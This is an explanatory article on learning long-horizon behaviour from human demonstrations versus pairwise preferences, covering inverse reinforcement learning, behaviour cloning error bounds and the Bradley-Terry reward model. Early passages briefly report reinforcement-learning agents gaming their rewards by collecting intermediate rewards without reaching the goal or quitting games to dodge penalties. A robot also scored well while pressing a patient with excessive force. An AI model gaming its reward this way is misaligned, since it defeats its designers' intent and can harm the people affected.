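# Learning from human preferences versus demonstrations for temporally extended behaviours

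## Two ways to teach a machine a long task

A machine can learn a task that nobody has programmed step by step from either demonstrations or preferences. In the first method, a demonstrator performs the task and the machine learns from the recording. In the second, a judge watches the machine's own attempts, two at a time, and says which is better. In 2000, Ng and Russell published algorithms for inferring a goal from demonstrations. Learning from preferences in its present form goes back to 2011, when two research groups introduced it independently, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023). Choosing between the two methods is harder when the task is long, because long tasks are harder to perform and harder to judge from a short look.

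Both methods use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation (the state), takes an action and ends up in a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one whole attempt at the task, and a clip (papers often say "segment") is a short stretch of a trajectory. A reward function scores the agent's behaviour at each step, and the return is the sum of those scores over a trajectory or clip. Training adjusts the policy to make the return large. The horizon is the number of steps in the task.

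Many algorithms also discount, which means that they count later rewards for less. In the notation that Kaufmann and colleagues use, the return of a trajectory τ with H steps is

R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … + γ^(H−1) R(s_(H−1), a_(H−1)),

where s and a are the state and the action at each step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 this is the plain sum. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than one per cent of its face value, so even a mild discount matters a good deal when the horizon is long.

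### Why not just write the reward down?

A designer who can write a good reward function needs neither demonstrations nor comparisons, but often nobody can write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which scaled up learning from comparisons to large neural networks, gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The designer would have to express "clean" or "scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensor readings.

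Designers must also choose when to give the reward. A reward that arrives only on completion matches the intention well, but an untrained agent almost never earns it and so has little to learn from. Smaller rewards along the way speed up learning but create loopholes. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to escape penalties. Longer tasks need more of these intermediate rewards. *RDA* (2026), which presents an automated reward designer that splits a task into subtasks, calls manual reward design impractical for complex, temporally extended tasks.

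Language models now write reward functions that typically do far better than human-written ones on the usual benchmarks, but a high score still does not mean that a robot behaves as intended. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six automated systems on simulated robots, and two of its authors also rated the resulting behaviour. Of 67 policies for humanoid robots, nine earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, and both raters judged all nine unnatural. The benchmark's reward was partly at fault, because scripted humanoids that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place earned comparable amounts. Two raters are a small panel, but a robot that rocks in place is clearly not walking. In another task, a robot that had to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the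 weight of 300 kilograms.

### What the person does

A person gives a demonstration by operating the machine. In the user study in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), participants steered a robot from a keyboard after some time to get used to it. Several found it difficult, and one wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot."

In the 2017 experiments, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared behaviours by watching pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. For each pair, usually called a query, they marked one clip as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

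People need skill at a task to demonstrate it, but they can compare two attempts if they can recognise the better one. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) draw much the same contrast in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. It matters most when few people have the skill, as with controlling a robot that has many joints and a body nothing like a human one. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine, so even a skilled demonstration can teach the wrong behaviour.

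Judging a behaviour can still be difficult, because a rater who cannot see what determines success is no better placed than a demonstrator who cannot work the controls. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, raters' verdicts on whether a robot had completed its task correlated closely with the benchmark score for manipulation jobs such as pressing a button (0.78), but much less for robots that assist patients (0.36). Success in assisting patients depends on things like contact force, which a video does not show.

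People's choices may also fail to fit any reward function. Someone who compares robot behaviours by position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three, can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. No assignment of scores can reproduce this cycle. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, use this case to argue for training directly on pairwise preferences, without a reward function. They describe earlier methods of this kind as inefficient over long horizons and propose an algorithm meant to fix this. Most other work sets such cycles aside and trains the agent on a reward model, a learned function that stands in for the unknown reward.

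### Three senses of "temporally extended"

A temporally extended behaviour is one that an observer can judge only over many steps. The term covers three properties, which need separating because a method can handle one and fail on another.

In the simplest case, a behaviour is temporally extended only because it lasts longer than a single frame. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a simulated one-legged robot learned from comparisons to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. One frame of a flip looks much like one frame of a fall, so the judge needs to see several frames in sequence. But the outcome of a flip is soon visible, so a clip of a second or two shows most of what matters.

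Delayed feedback is a separate problem from task length. In exploration-heavy Atari games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent may have to act for a long time before it scores a single point, and until then it cannot tell the moves that lead towards the point from those that lead nowhere. Long tasks do not always have this problem. A walking robot takes thousands of steps, but a bad stride is apparent immediately.

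The order of events can also matter. Fetching a key and opening a chest is worth something only if the key comes first. The reward then depends on what happened earlier as well as on the present situation, so it is history-dependent ("non-Markovian" in most papers). Standard reinforcement learning assumes that rewards do not depend on history. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, an early treatment of the problem, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove called the assumption of history independence often inappropriate, especially for rewards.

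A small version of the key-and-chest task shows the difficulty precisely. It has three cells in a row, with a key in the left cell, an empty hall in the middle and a chest in the right cell. The agent starts in the hall, moves one cell left or right at each step, and observes only which cell it is in. It gets one point for reaching the chest if it has already visited the key, and nothing otherwise.

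| | Cells visited, in order | Moves | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route A | hall, key, hall, chest, hall | left, right, right, left | 1 |
| Route B | hall, chest, hall, key, hall | right, left, left, right | 0 |

Route B is route A run backwards. Both routes visit the same cells the same number of times. They even make the same moves from each cell: one left and one right from the hall, one right from the key, one left from the chest. So any reward function that looks only at the current cell and the current move adds up to the same total on both routes, although one opens the chest and the other does not. (Discounting can pull the totals apart, but only by paying more for whichever end of the row the agent reaches sooner. It still takes no account of the key.)

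Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, trained agents on a larger task of this kind. Their agent moves around a two-dimensional space for up to 100 steps and observes only its position. A treasure zone gives no reward until the agent has entered a key zone. They write the return as a sum of terms R(s_t, a_t, h_(t+1)), where h is a hidden state, a memory that is updated at each step. In the three-cell example, h needs only one bit, which records whether the agent has been to the key. Once the agent can observe that bit along with its cell, the reward becomes an ordinary one again. This works whenever somebody knows which bit to add, but Bacchus and colleagues warned that finding a good way to extend the state generally takes "considerable cleverness".

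### Copying the actions or inferring the goal

A learner can use recorded demonstrations in two ways. Behaviour cloning copies the demonstrator's actions, using supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the action taken in each recorded state. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then trains a policy to maximise that reward.

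The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. Cloning yields rules such as "turn right at this intersection", and can fail at an intersection the expert never visited. IRL might instead learn that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which is useful anywhere in the city.

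The gap can widen on long tasks. A cloned policy's small mistakes gradually lead it into situations unlike those in the recordings, where it makes worse mistakes. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, judges cloning poorly suited to long-horizon reasoning because an early mistake can derail everything after it. Cloning does have the practical advantage that it can work from the recordings alone, whereas IRL, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out, assumes that the agent can practise in the environment once it has a reward.

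The distinction matters because many experiments that appear to compare demonstrations with preferences use cloning on the demonstration side. Ibarz and colleagues cite IRL as the way to learn a task from experts, but the baseline in their nine Atari games is imitation, a policy fitted to human play with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Their choice is partly understandable, since *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) reports that when researchers tried the leading IRL methods on Atari in 2018, the methods failed even with near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. The keyboard study described above is one of the exceptions, as it compares preferences with a Bayesian form of IRL instead of cloning. Where preferences have beaten cloning, it remains open whether they would also have beaten a reward inferred from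 the same recordings.

### The question in its precise form

Which method produces better behaviour for a given task and amount of human time, and how does the answer change with the number of comparisons?

Human effort has to be measured in time for both methods, because one demonstration and one comparison take different amounts of it. A demonstration takes as long as the task, plus the time the person needs to learn the controls. A comparison takes seconds, but training can require thousands of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* puts 5,000 comparisons at roughly five hours of work. At that rate, the schedules that Ibarz and colleagues tried, which ranged from about 1,100 to 6,800 comparisons, would take from a little over an hour to nearly seven hours.

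"Better behaviour" also has to be measured. In a video game the measure is the score, which the experimenters hide from the learner and use only for evaluation. A backflip has no score, so a person has to judge it. Where a score exists, researchers often save money with synthetic labels, which are answers given by a program that knows the true reward instead of by a person. These answers take no human time, so converting them into hours requires a guess about how well people would have done. On the simulated robots in the 2017 paper, human answers were typically between half as efficient as the program's and equally efficient, though on one task they did better.

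The question specifies the number of comparisons because demonstrations are typically finished before training starts, while comparisons can keep coming as the agent trains, with each batch drawn from what it has just learned to do. The results of learning from preferences therefore vary with the number of comparisons collected, and the method that does better at 1,000 comparisons may not do better at 5,000.

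## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

The first obstacle for inverse reinforcement learning is that many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called this problem degeneracy. They proposed using linear programming to find a reward under which the demonstrated policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

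Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can do well without finding the true reward. They described each state by a list of features, such as a car's distance from the kerb and whether it is in reverse, and took the reward to be a weighted sum of these features. The return of a trajectory τ is then w·f(τ), where f(τ) lists the feature totals along the trajectory and w lists the weights. A learner whose average totals match the demonstrator's also matches the demonstrator's average return, whatever the weights are.

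Their algorithm finds a reward under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy tried so far by as much as possible, trains a new policy on that reward, and repeats until no reward gives the demonstrator a large advantage. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning. Learning Decisions from Preferences*, a set of McGill University lecture slides, gives a parking example in which the learner studied tidy, sloppy or reverse-heavy driving in some car parks and reproduced each style in others. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) describes the limits of the guarantee. The learner will not surpass the demonstrator, and it may do arbitrarily badly where the same actions have different effects.

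### Maximum entropy, step by step

Many different mixtures of behaviour have the same feature totals, so matching totals still leaves a choice open. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled it by taking the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrator's totals and is otherwise as uncommitted as possible, which means the one with the highest entropy. Where actions have predictable effects, that distribution is

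P(τ | w) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = the sum of exp(w·f(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′.

The probability of a trajectory is thus proportional to the exponential of its return. A demonstrator who behaves this way is called Boltzmann-rational. If the returns of two trajectories differ by one, the trajectory with the higher return is about 2.7 times as likely, so one clumsy demonstration makes a reward function less probable but does not rule it out.

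Dividing by Z(w) makes each trajectory's probability depend on the rewards of all the others. Ziebart and colleagues show why this matters with three equally good routes from A to B. One route separates from the others at the first junction, and the other two share a road before they split. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that normalises separately at each junction gives the first route a half and the other two a quarter each, even though all three are equally good. It also gives different probabilities for the journey back.

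Learning means finding the weights that make the recorded demonstrations most probable. For one demonstration the log-probability is w·f(τ) − log Z(w). The derivative of the first term is f(τ), and the derivative of log Z(w) is the average of f over all trajectories under the current weights. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient is therefore

∇L(w) = (the demonstrator's average feature totals) − (the totals expected under the current reward).

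Suppose a driver can choose between a route with one left turn and a route with three, and takes the first on nine trips out of ten. The driver averages 1.2 left turns. With a weight of zero on left turns, the model gives the routes equal probability, so its expected number of left turns is 2. The gradient is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, so the weight goes down. It stops at about −1.1, where the model gives the first route a probability of 0.9 and the expected number of left turns is 1.2. This matches the driver's average, as Abbeel and Ng's condition requires, but now only one distribution satisfies the condition.

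### What length does to the computation

The average over all trajectories is the hard part of the gradient to compute. With 4 actions and 20 steps there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, action sequences, and each further step multiplies the number by four. Listing them all is infeasible for long tasks.

Ziebart and colleagues avoid the list by dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by reusing the answers to shorter ones. Write Z(s, k) for the sum of the exponentiated returns of everything that can happen from state s with k steps left. With no steps left it is 1. Otherwise, when actions have predictable effects,

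Z(s, k) = exp(r(s)) × the sum over actions a of Z(s′, k − 1),

where r(s) is the reward in s and s′ is the state to which action a leads. A backward pass fills in this table from the end of the task to the start. The share that each action contributes to the sum is the probability of taking it. A forward pass then starts from the initial state and uses these probabilities to work out how often the agent should visit each state, and the visit counts give the expected feature totals. On a grid of 100 cells, 20 steps and 4 actions need about 8,000 small calculations per pass. Doubling the horizon doubles that figure, whereas it would square the number of sequences.

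This shortcut works only if the reward depends on the current state alone. All trajectories that reach a given cell with the same number of steps left then have the same possible future rewards, so a single sum over those futures can be used for all of them. If a chest gives a reward only to an agent holding a key, trajectories that reach the same cell with and without the key have different possible future rewards, so the state must include whether the agent has the key.

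Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a map of over 300,000 road segments. Given the start and destination of 7,403 trips kept out of training, the model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route. Predicting the fastest route scored 72 per cent, and a model that normalised junction by junction scored 77 per cent. The gain over the junction-by-junction model is small, but the method had to plan whole journeys, and it inferred the drivers' preferences from only 22 features, such as road type and turns. To save time, the researchers normalised over a set of reasonably good routes instead of every possible one.

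Ziebart's formula is only approximate when the outcomes of actions depend heavily on chance. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles chance properly by letting each choice depend only on what the demonstrator could have known at that moment. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

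### Bayesian and adversarial versions

Bayesian IRL represents the ambiguity with a posterior, which gives a probability for each candidate reward function. It computes the posterior from the demonstrations, a prior (how plausible each reward function was beforehand) and a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. The usual model makes an action's probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)), where Q* is the best return still obtainable after taking action a in state s. Q* accounts for delayed consequences, but scoring a candidate reward requires first working out how to act well under it, which gets harder as the task gets longer.

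Neither Bayesian IRL in this form nor the backward pass works when there are too many states to list. By Tucker and colleagues' count, an agent playing an Atari game receives 28,224 numbers at a time after the usual preprocessing, compared with 376 for a simulated humanoid robot. The average in the gradient can instead be estimated from a sample of trajectories. Guided Cost Learning, published in 2016, was the first method to do this with a neural-network reward and no prior knowledge of how the world responds to actions. On long tasks, sampling is difficult because good trajectories dominate the average and a poor policy rarely produces them, so the policy has to improve along with the reward.

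Adversarial IRL builds this into the training. Demonstrations and an environment to practise in go in, and a reward function and a trained policy come out. In each round the current policy makes some attempts, and a classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from the policy's. The classifier has a fixed form,

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and f is the reward being learned. The policy then trains on f, which makes its steps harder to tell from the demonstrator's, and the next round begins. Judging single steps gives a much steadier signal than judging whole trajectories. But when training succeeds completely, f equals the advantage, that is, how much better an action is in the long run than what the best policy would achieve on average from the same state. The delayed consequences are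 already folded into it, and they belong to the environment in which the agent practised. A close relative, generative adversarial imitation learning, dispenses with recovering the reward and trains only the policy.

Tucker and colleagues ran the disappointing 2018 Atari trials mentioned earlier, using adversarial IRL. They gave the learner eight trajectories from an expert program trained on the true score. An almost unmodified version of the method never beat random play in Atari games. The researchers then trained the classifier on more of the policy's past attempts, and in some runs compressed the screen image first. The improved versions played nearly as well as the expert in *Catcher*, a simple game about catching falling blocks. In the racing game *Enduro*, they scored some points, while the expert scored more than 400. The policies had learned to accelerate and stay on the road but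 not to avoid other cars.

The paper gives reasons for the difficulty besides the size of the screen. A shot that misses by one pixel earns nothing, so the reward changes abruptly, whereas a robot's would change smoothly. Also, good players may dodge either left or right, and a learner that rewards both about equally can end up doing neither and crash.

Researchers have since done better by adding information about which demonstrations are good. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* introduced T-REX, which learns from roughly ranked demonstrations and can outplay the demonstrator. Its successor, D-REX, produces the ranking automatically by cloning the demonstrator, mixing in more and more random actions, and assuming that more noise means worse play. Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, report that T-REX struggles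 with *Montezuma's Revenge* and *H.E.R.O.*, probably in part because stretches from different stages of a long game are hard to compare.

### How a copier's mistakes add up

Behaviour cloning doesn't require inferring a reward, but the standard objection is that its losses can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross and Bagnell gave the argument its usual form in 2010. Suppose that a clone errs with probability ε at each step, and that each step is worth at most one point. Over H steps, it makes about εH mistakes. Any of them may take it somewhere the demonstrator never went and make it lose all the remaining points, up to H. The total loss can therefore reach εH². If the clone errs once in a thousand steps, it loses at most about 10 of 100 points on a 100-step task, but could lose all 1,000 points on a 1,000-step task.

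The usual remedy is to let the learner act, then ask the demonstrator what to do in the states the learner reaches. DAgger, the best-known such procedure, reduces the dependence on H from quadratic to linear, provided that a single bad action is recoverable. It also needs the demonstrator to be available throughout training.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that cloning itself often escapes the square. They train the clone with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it according to how little probability it gave to the demonstrator's action, and they count whole trajectories instead of single steps. Either the clone agrees with the demonstrator from start to finish and loses nothing, or it departs somewhere and loses at most R, the largest possible return. The chance of a departure comes out the same along the demonstrator's path as along the clone's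 own, so errors on the recordings do predict how the clone will fare alone. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, the loss is at most on the order of

R × log|Π| / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of policies the learner chooses among. H does not appear. If the task pays one point for success, length makes no difference to the bound. If every step pays a point, then R = H and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon.

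The result requires that the demonstrator's policy be among the candidates and that all steps share one set of parameters, as in nearly all practical systems. The quadratic dependence on the horizon returns when each step has a separate rule, or when the demonstrator acts partly at random in a task that gives reward at every step. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites a proof that this dependence is unavoidable in the worst case for policies stored as plain tables, even if the learner can question the expert. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *BeamRider*, the clone's normalised shortfall did not grow with the horizon, and in *BeamRider* it shrank slightly. However, the demonstrators were trained programs, which a network can copy more exactly than it can copy a person who sees things the robot's sensors miss.

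Robots are also hard to clone because a joint can move by any amount, and a clone never matches that amount exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs tasks in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the horizon, even though disturbances in these systems die out without correction. The recordings fit two different systems, and corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other. The proof covers every method that learns from recordings alone, including IRL without practice. These tasks are worst cases. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, but a longer horizon did not make its imitation worse.

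Simchowitz and colleagues found that more elaborate policies and more varied demonstrations can avoid compounding errors. One such policy uses action chunking, in which the robot commits to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) combines chunking with demonstrators who deliberately explore. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) suggests that chunking helps because the policy predicts actions from earlier states, rather than because fewer decisions make the task shorter. A policy that merely acts on a delayed view of the state reduces compounding just as much.

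The most worrying new result for human teachers concerns noise. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a demonstrator who makes a random slip with probability η at each step, and a learner that must do as well as the demonstrator would without slips. The number of recordings needed grows as (1 − η)^(−H), where H is the horizon, or the number of steps in the task. With slips on 5 per cent of steps, that factor is about 170 for a 100-step task and about 28,500 for a 200-step task. A rough intuition is that only about six in a thousand 100-step recordings would contain no slips. If the learner can instead query the same unreliable demonstrator about states it reaches itself, the number of rounds grows only with the square of the horizon. In their experiments on modular addition and school mathematics problems, this did much better than cloning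 when the noise was high.

### What practice adds

Learning a reward and then practising addresses the cause of compounding errors. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent that trains by acting in the environment sees the results of its own mistakes during training, so they are not new to it later. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) likewise derives stronger guarantees for reward matching with access to the environment than for entirely offline imitation.

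Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a world of three rows. The top two rows give a reward and the bottom one does not, and the demonstrator always walks along the middle. Suppose the learner's policy sometimes slips down a row on the second step. A behavioural clone still goes straight on the first step, because the demonstrator did. A learner that tries out actions and sees their consequences finds that it should move up first, so that a slip lands it in the middle row. This departs from the demonstration but loses no reward.

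The amount of practice an agent needs also depends on the length of the task. Standard IRL trains a new policy for each new guess at the reward, and Swamy and colleagues prove that in the worst case this takes on the order of |A|^H interactions, where |A| is the number of actions and H is the horizon. For 4 actions and 20 steps, that is again about a trillion. Dynamic programming avoids this exponential growth when calculating the gradient, but the agent may still need that many attempts to find the right sequence. Swamy and colleagues avoid this by starting practice from states in the demonstrations, so that the agent can learn the end of the task without first having to reach it. The number of interactions then grows only polynomially with the horizon, but errors can again compound with the square of the horizon, because the agent no longer practises only from states its own behaviour leads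 to. Their compromise mixes both kinds of start, and on simulated robots it was more efficient than standard IRL. It assumes that somebody can put the environment into a chosen state, which is easy in a simulator but often laborious with a real robot.

### A long game of capture the flag

Crowley and colleagues dealt with long tasks differently, by having people demonstrate fewer, larger decisions. Their task was capture the flag between two teams of two boats, in games of up to 720 seconds with ten simulation updates a second. Instead of steering, the human players pressed keys to choose subtasks such as "attack", "guard" and "retreat", which the researchers had programmed in advance. From 50 games, 47 of them wins, the researchers cloned one policy that chooses subtasks and another that chooses the underlying steering actions. Against the same scripted opponent, the subtask policy won 99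 games out of 100 and the steering policy won 2. On real boats on the Charles River, with wind and current, the subtask policy won one game, lost one and drew one.

These numbers are for cloning, although the paper's subject is IRL. The researchers also learned a reward from noisy versions of the subtask policy, ranked by the amount of noise, and discarded pairs in which the ranking contradicted the score. The reward tracked captures by both sides and gave sensible values to games better than any it had trained on. On those games, D-REX's reward was mostly noise. But the researchers didn't train a policy on their reward, so the river games show that the subtask policy works outside the simulator and leave open whether a boat could have learned to play from the reward. The subtask policy also had an advantage, because somebody had already written the code for guarding and tagging.

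Splitting up the task also helps when an agent does train on a learned reward. *GORDON* (2026) learns one reward for a whole robot manipulation task without subtask labels. It then uses that reward to find the boundaries between subtasks and trains a policy for each in turn. Its robots succeeded in 74.4 per cent of attempts on average across four long tasks, 35.3 percentage points more than with RoboHorizon, an earlier system whose subtask rewards come from a language model. Robots trained on the competing rewards often got part of the way through a task but failed at the later stages.

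### When the demonstrations mislead

IRL relies on an assumption about how a demonstrator's choices relate to their goals, and any error in that assumption passes into the inferred reward. The Boltzmann model allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. *Data for IRL*, a summary of research from a Swiss summer programme, gives the example of a cautious person who takes a safe option over a risky one that is better on average. A learner that does not account for this caution infers that the safe option has a higher reward. False beliefs can cause similar errors: if someone takes a longer road because they have never heard of the shortcut, the learner may infer that there is a reward somewhere along it. Long tasks probably make both problems worse, since they require more planning and more knowledge of what lies ahead.

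Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied what a learner can infer from an unskilled demonstrator who may improve while being watched. If the only assumption is that the demonstrator's average shortfall in reward approaches zero over time, the learner can work out which actions are best but has no guarantee of finding out how much better they are. If the demonstrator's choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern, the learner can also estimate those differences, because the demonstrator keeps making mistakes that lose little reward more often than mistakes that lose a lot.

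People cannot demonstrate some behaviours. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) compare the teacher in such cases to a sports coach, who can give the athlete useful feedback but cannot provide a trajectory for IRL to learn from. Simplified controls like those in capture the flag reduce the skill a demonstrator needs, but only where engineers can already program the component skills.

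Demonstrations from too few situations leave the reward undetermined, though this shows up only later. If every fast road in a set of recordings is also wide, the learner cannot distinguish a preference for speed from a preference for width. The two preferences predict different routes only in a city with fast, narrow roads. Recordings that stop early cause a similar problem. *Data for IRL* shows part of a journey that would make equal sense with the goal in any of six states.

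Adding more recordings of the same kind does not help when the state omits something that matters. *Data for IRL* tested this on a key-and-chest world with no feature showing whether the agent has the key. Maximum-entropy IRL placed some reward along the route but missed the connection between key and chest. The causal version did much better on this example, though it does not solve the general problem. *SARM* (2025), which proposes a robot reward model that tracks the stages of a task, says IRL is hard to use on long, high-dimensional problems because it is sensitive to hidden information and because many rewards fit the same demonstrations. Newer reward models that estimate a robot's progress from video have a related weakness. According to *RoboLongR* (2026), a high progress estimate does not establish that the robot completed the earlier steps on which later ones depend, so its own reward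 model adds a memory of what the robot has already done.

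## Learning a reward from comparisons of clips

A robot swarm is hard to teach by demonstration because the goal concerns what the robots achieve together, so an expert cannot steer one robot through its part or specify its reward. The expert can still watch an attempt and judge whether it is better than the best one so far. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) built a learning method on these judgements, extending a version they introduced in 2011.

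In each round the robot makes an attempt and the expert ranks it against the previous best. The robot then revises its estimate of the expert's preferences and picks a new policy. The estimate is a weighted sum of features, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, but nobody has to design the features. The robot groups similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each trajectory by the fraction of time it spends in each cluster. It then looks for weights that give each preferred trajectory a higher score, by some margin, than the one it was ranked above, with a penalty for exceptions. On two simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and planning a cancer treatment, about two dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy.

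An expert who watches whole attempts also sees how they end, and so can take late consequences into account. But the order of events is still a problem. Time fractions do not record it, so routes A and B in the key-and-chest example would get the same score however the expert ranked them. Whole attempts also take a long time to watch.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had an expert compare pairs of short runs instead. A run lasted 10 steps in three of their four simulated tasks and 300 steps, only a few seconds, in the fourth, which was riding a bicycle. Both runs in a pair started from the same state, so the expert did not have to allow for one policy having an easier start. The expert was a program that knew a good policy and tended to prefer whichever run was closer to what that policy would have done. The experiments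 therefore show that comparisons of short runs can contain enough information to learn from, but not whether people can provide that information.

### The training loop

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the researchers put real people in the expert's place and used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
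2. The system cuts pairs of clips from the agent's recent trajectories and shows them to a person.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the answers collected so far, and the agent trains on the updated model.

An agent may need thousands of hours of experience, more than any person could score. The reward model can score every step after people have judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions. The two clips in a pair usually begin in different situations, because the researchers did not assume that they could reset the environment to any state they chose. They trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and averaged their outputs. They also favoured pairs on which the three models disagreed. This crude way of choosing queries made the results worse on some tasks.

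Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects rewards to answers. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. Write R̂₁ and R̂₂ for the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

P₁ = exp(R̂₁) / (exp(R̂₁) + exp(R̂₂)),

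and P₂ = 1 − P₁. This is the Boltzmann rule from maximum-entropy IRL with only two options to choose from, which removes a large computational problem. Maximum-entropy IRL has to weigh each demonstration against every possible trajectory, whereas in a comparison the only alternative is the other clip. The denominator has two terms however long the task is, and computing it requires no planning. The agent still has to solve the long task afterwards, by ordinary reinforcement learning.

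The reward model is trained to minimise the cross-entropy loss,

loss = − the sum over all answers of (μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log P₂).

Here μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0 if the person chose the first clip, the values are swapped if they chose the second, and both are ½ for a tie. The researchers left out pairs that the person could not compare. If the predicted rewards add up to 3 for the first clip and 1 for the second, P₁ is 0.88. The person's answer then adds 0.13 to the loss if they chose the first clip and 2.13 if they chose the second. In the second case, training will change the predicted rewards to make that answer more probable.

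People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better, and the formula makes no provision for that. If two clips differ by 10, it gives a slip a chance of about one in 22,000. The researchers therefore assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random, which changes the predicted chance to

0.9 × P₁ + 0.05.

The prediction now always lies between 5 and 95 per cent. A mistaken answer on that pair adds about 3 to the loss instead of 10, so training is less likely to distort the reward model to fit it.

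### Spreading one answer over many steps

The reward model has to score single steps, but a person judges a whole clip and doesn't indicate which steps mattered. A clip lasted 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the robot, and 25 steps in the Atari games.

The formula treats every step in a clip equally. If the person prefers the first clip, the derivative of the log-probability of that answer is 1 − P₁ with respect to the reward of each step in the first clip, and −(1 − P₁) with respect to the reward of each step in the second. When P₁ is 0.88, each step in the preferred clip gets an upward push of 0.12 and each step in the rejected clip gets an equal downward push. If the person preferred the first clip because of a single good shot, its other 24 steps still get the same push as the shot.

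Only further comparisons can separate the steps that matter from those that don't. Suppose a person prefers a clip in which a car accelerates and overtakes to one in which it accelerates and leaves the road. Acceleration occurs in both clips, so its effect cancels out. The answer implies that overtaking is better than leaving the road, but it could be that overtaking is good, that leaving the road is bad, or both. A second comparison, between a clip of braking and overtaking and a clip of braking and driving straight on, would show whether overtaking is better than driving straight on. Over many such pairs, irrelevant steps appear about equally often in preferred and rejected clips, so their effects on the learned reward roughly cancel, while the steps that matter appear consistently more often in one or the other.

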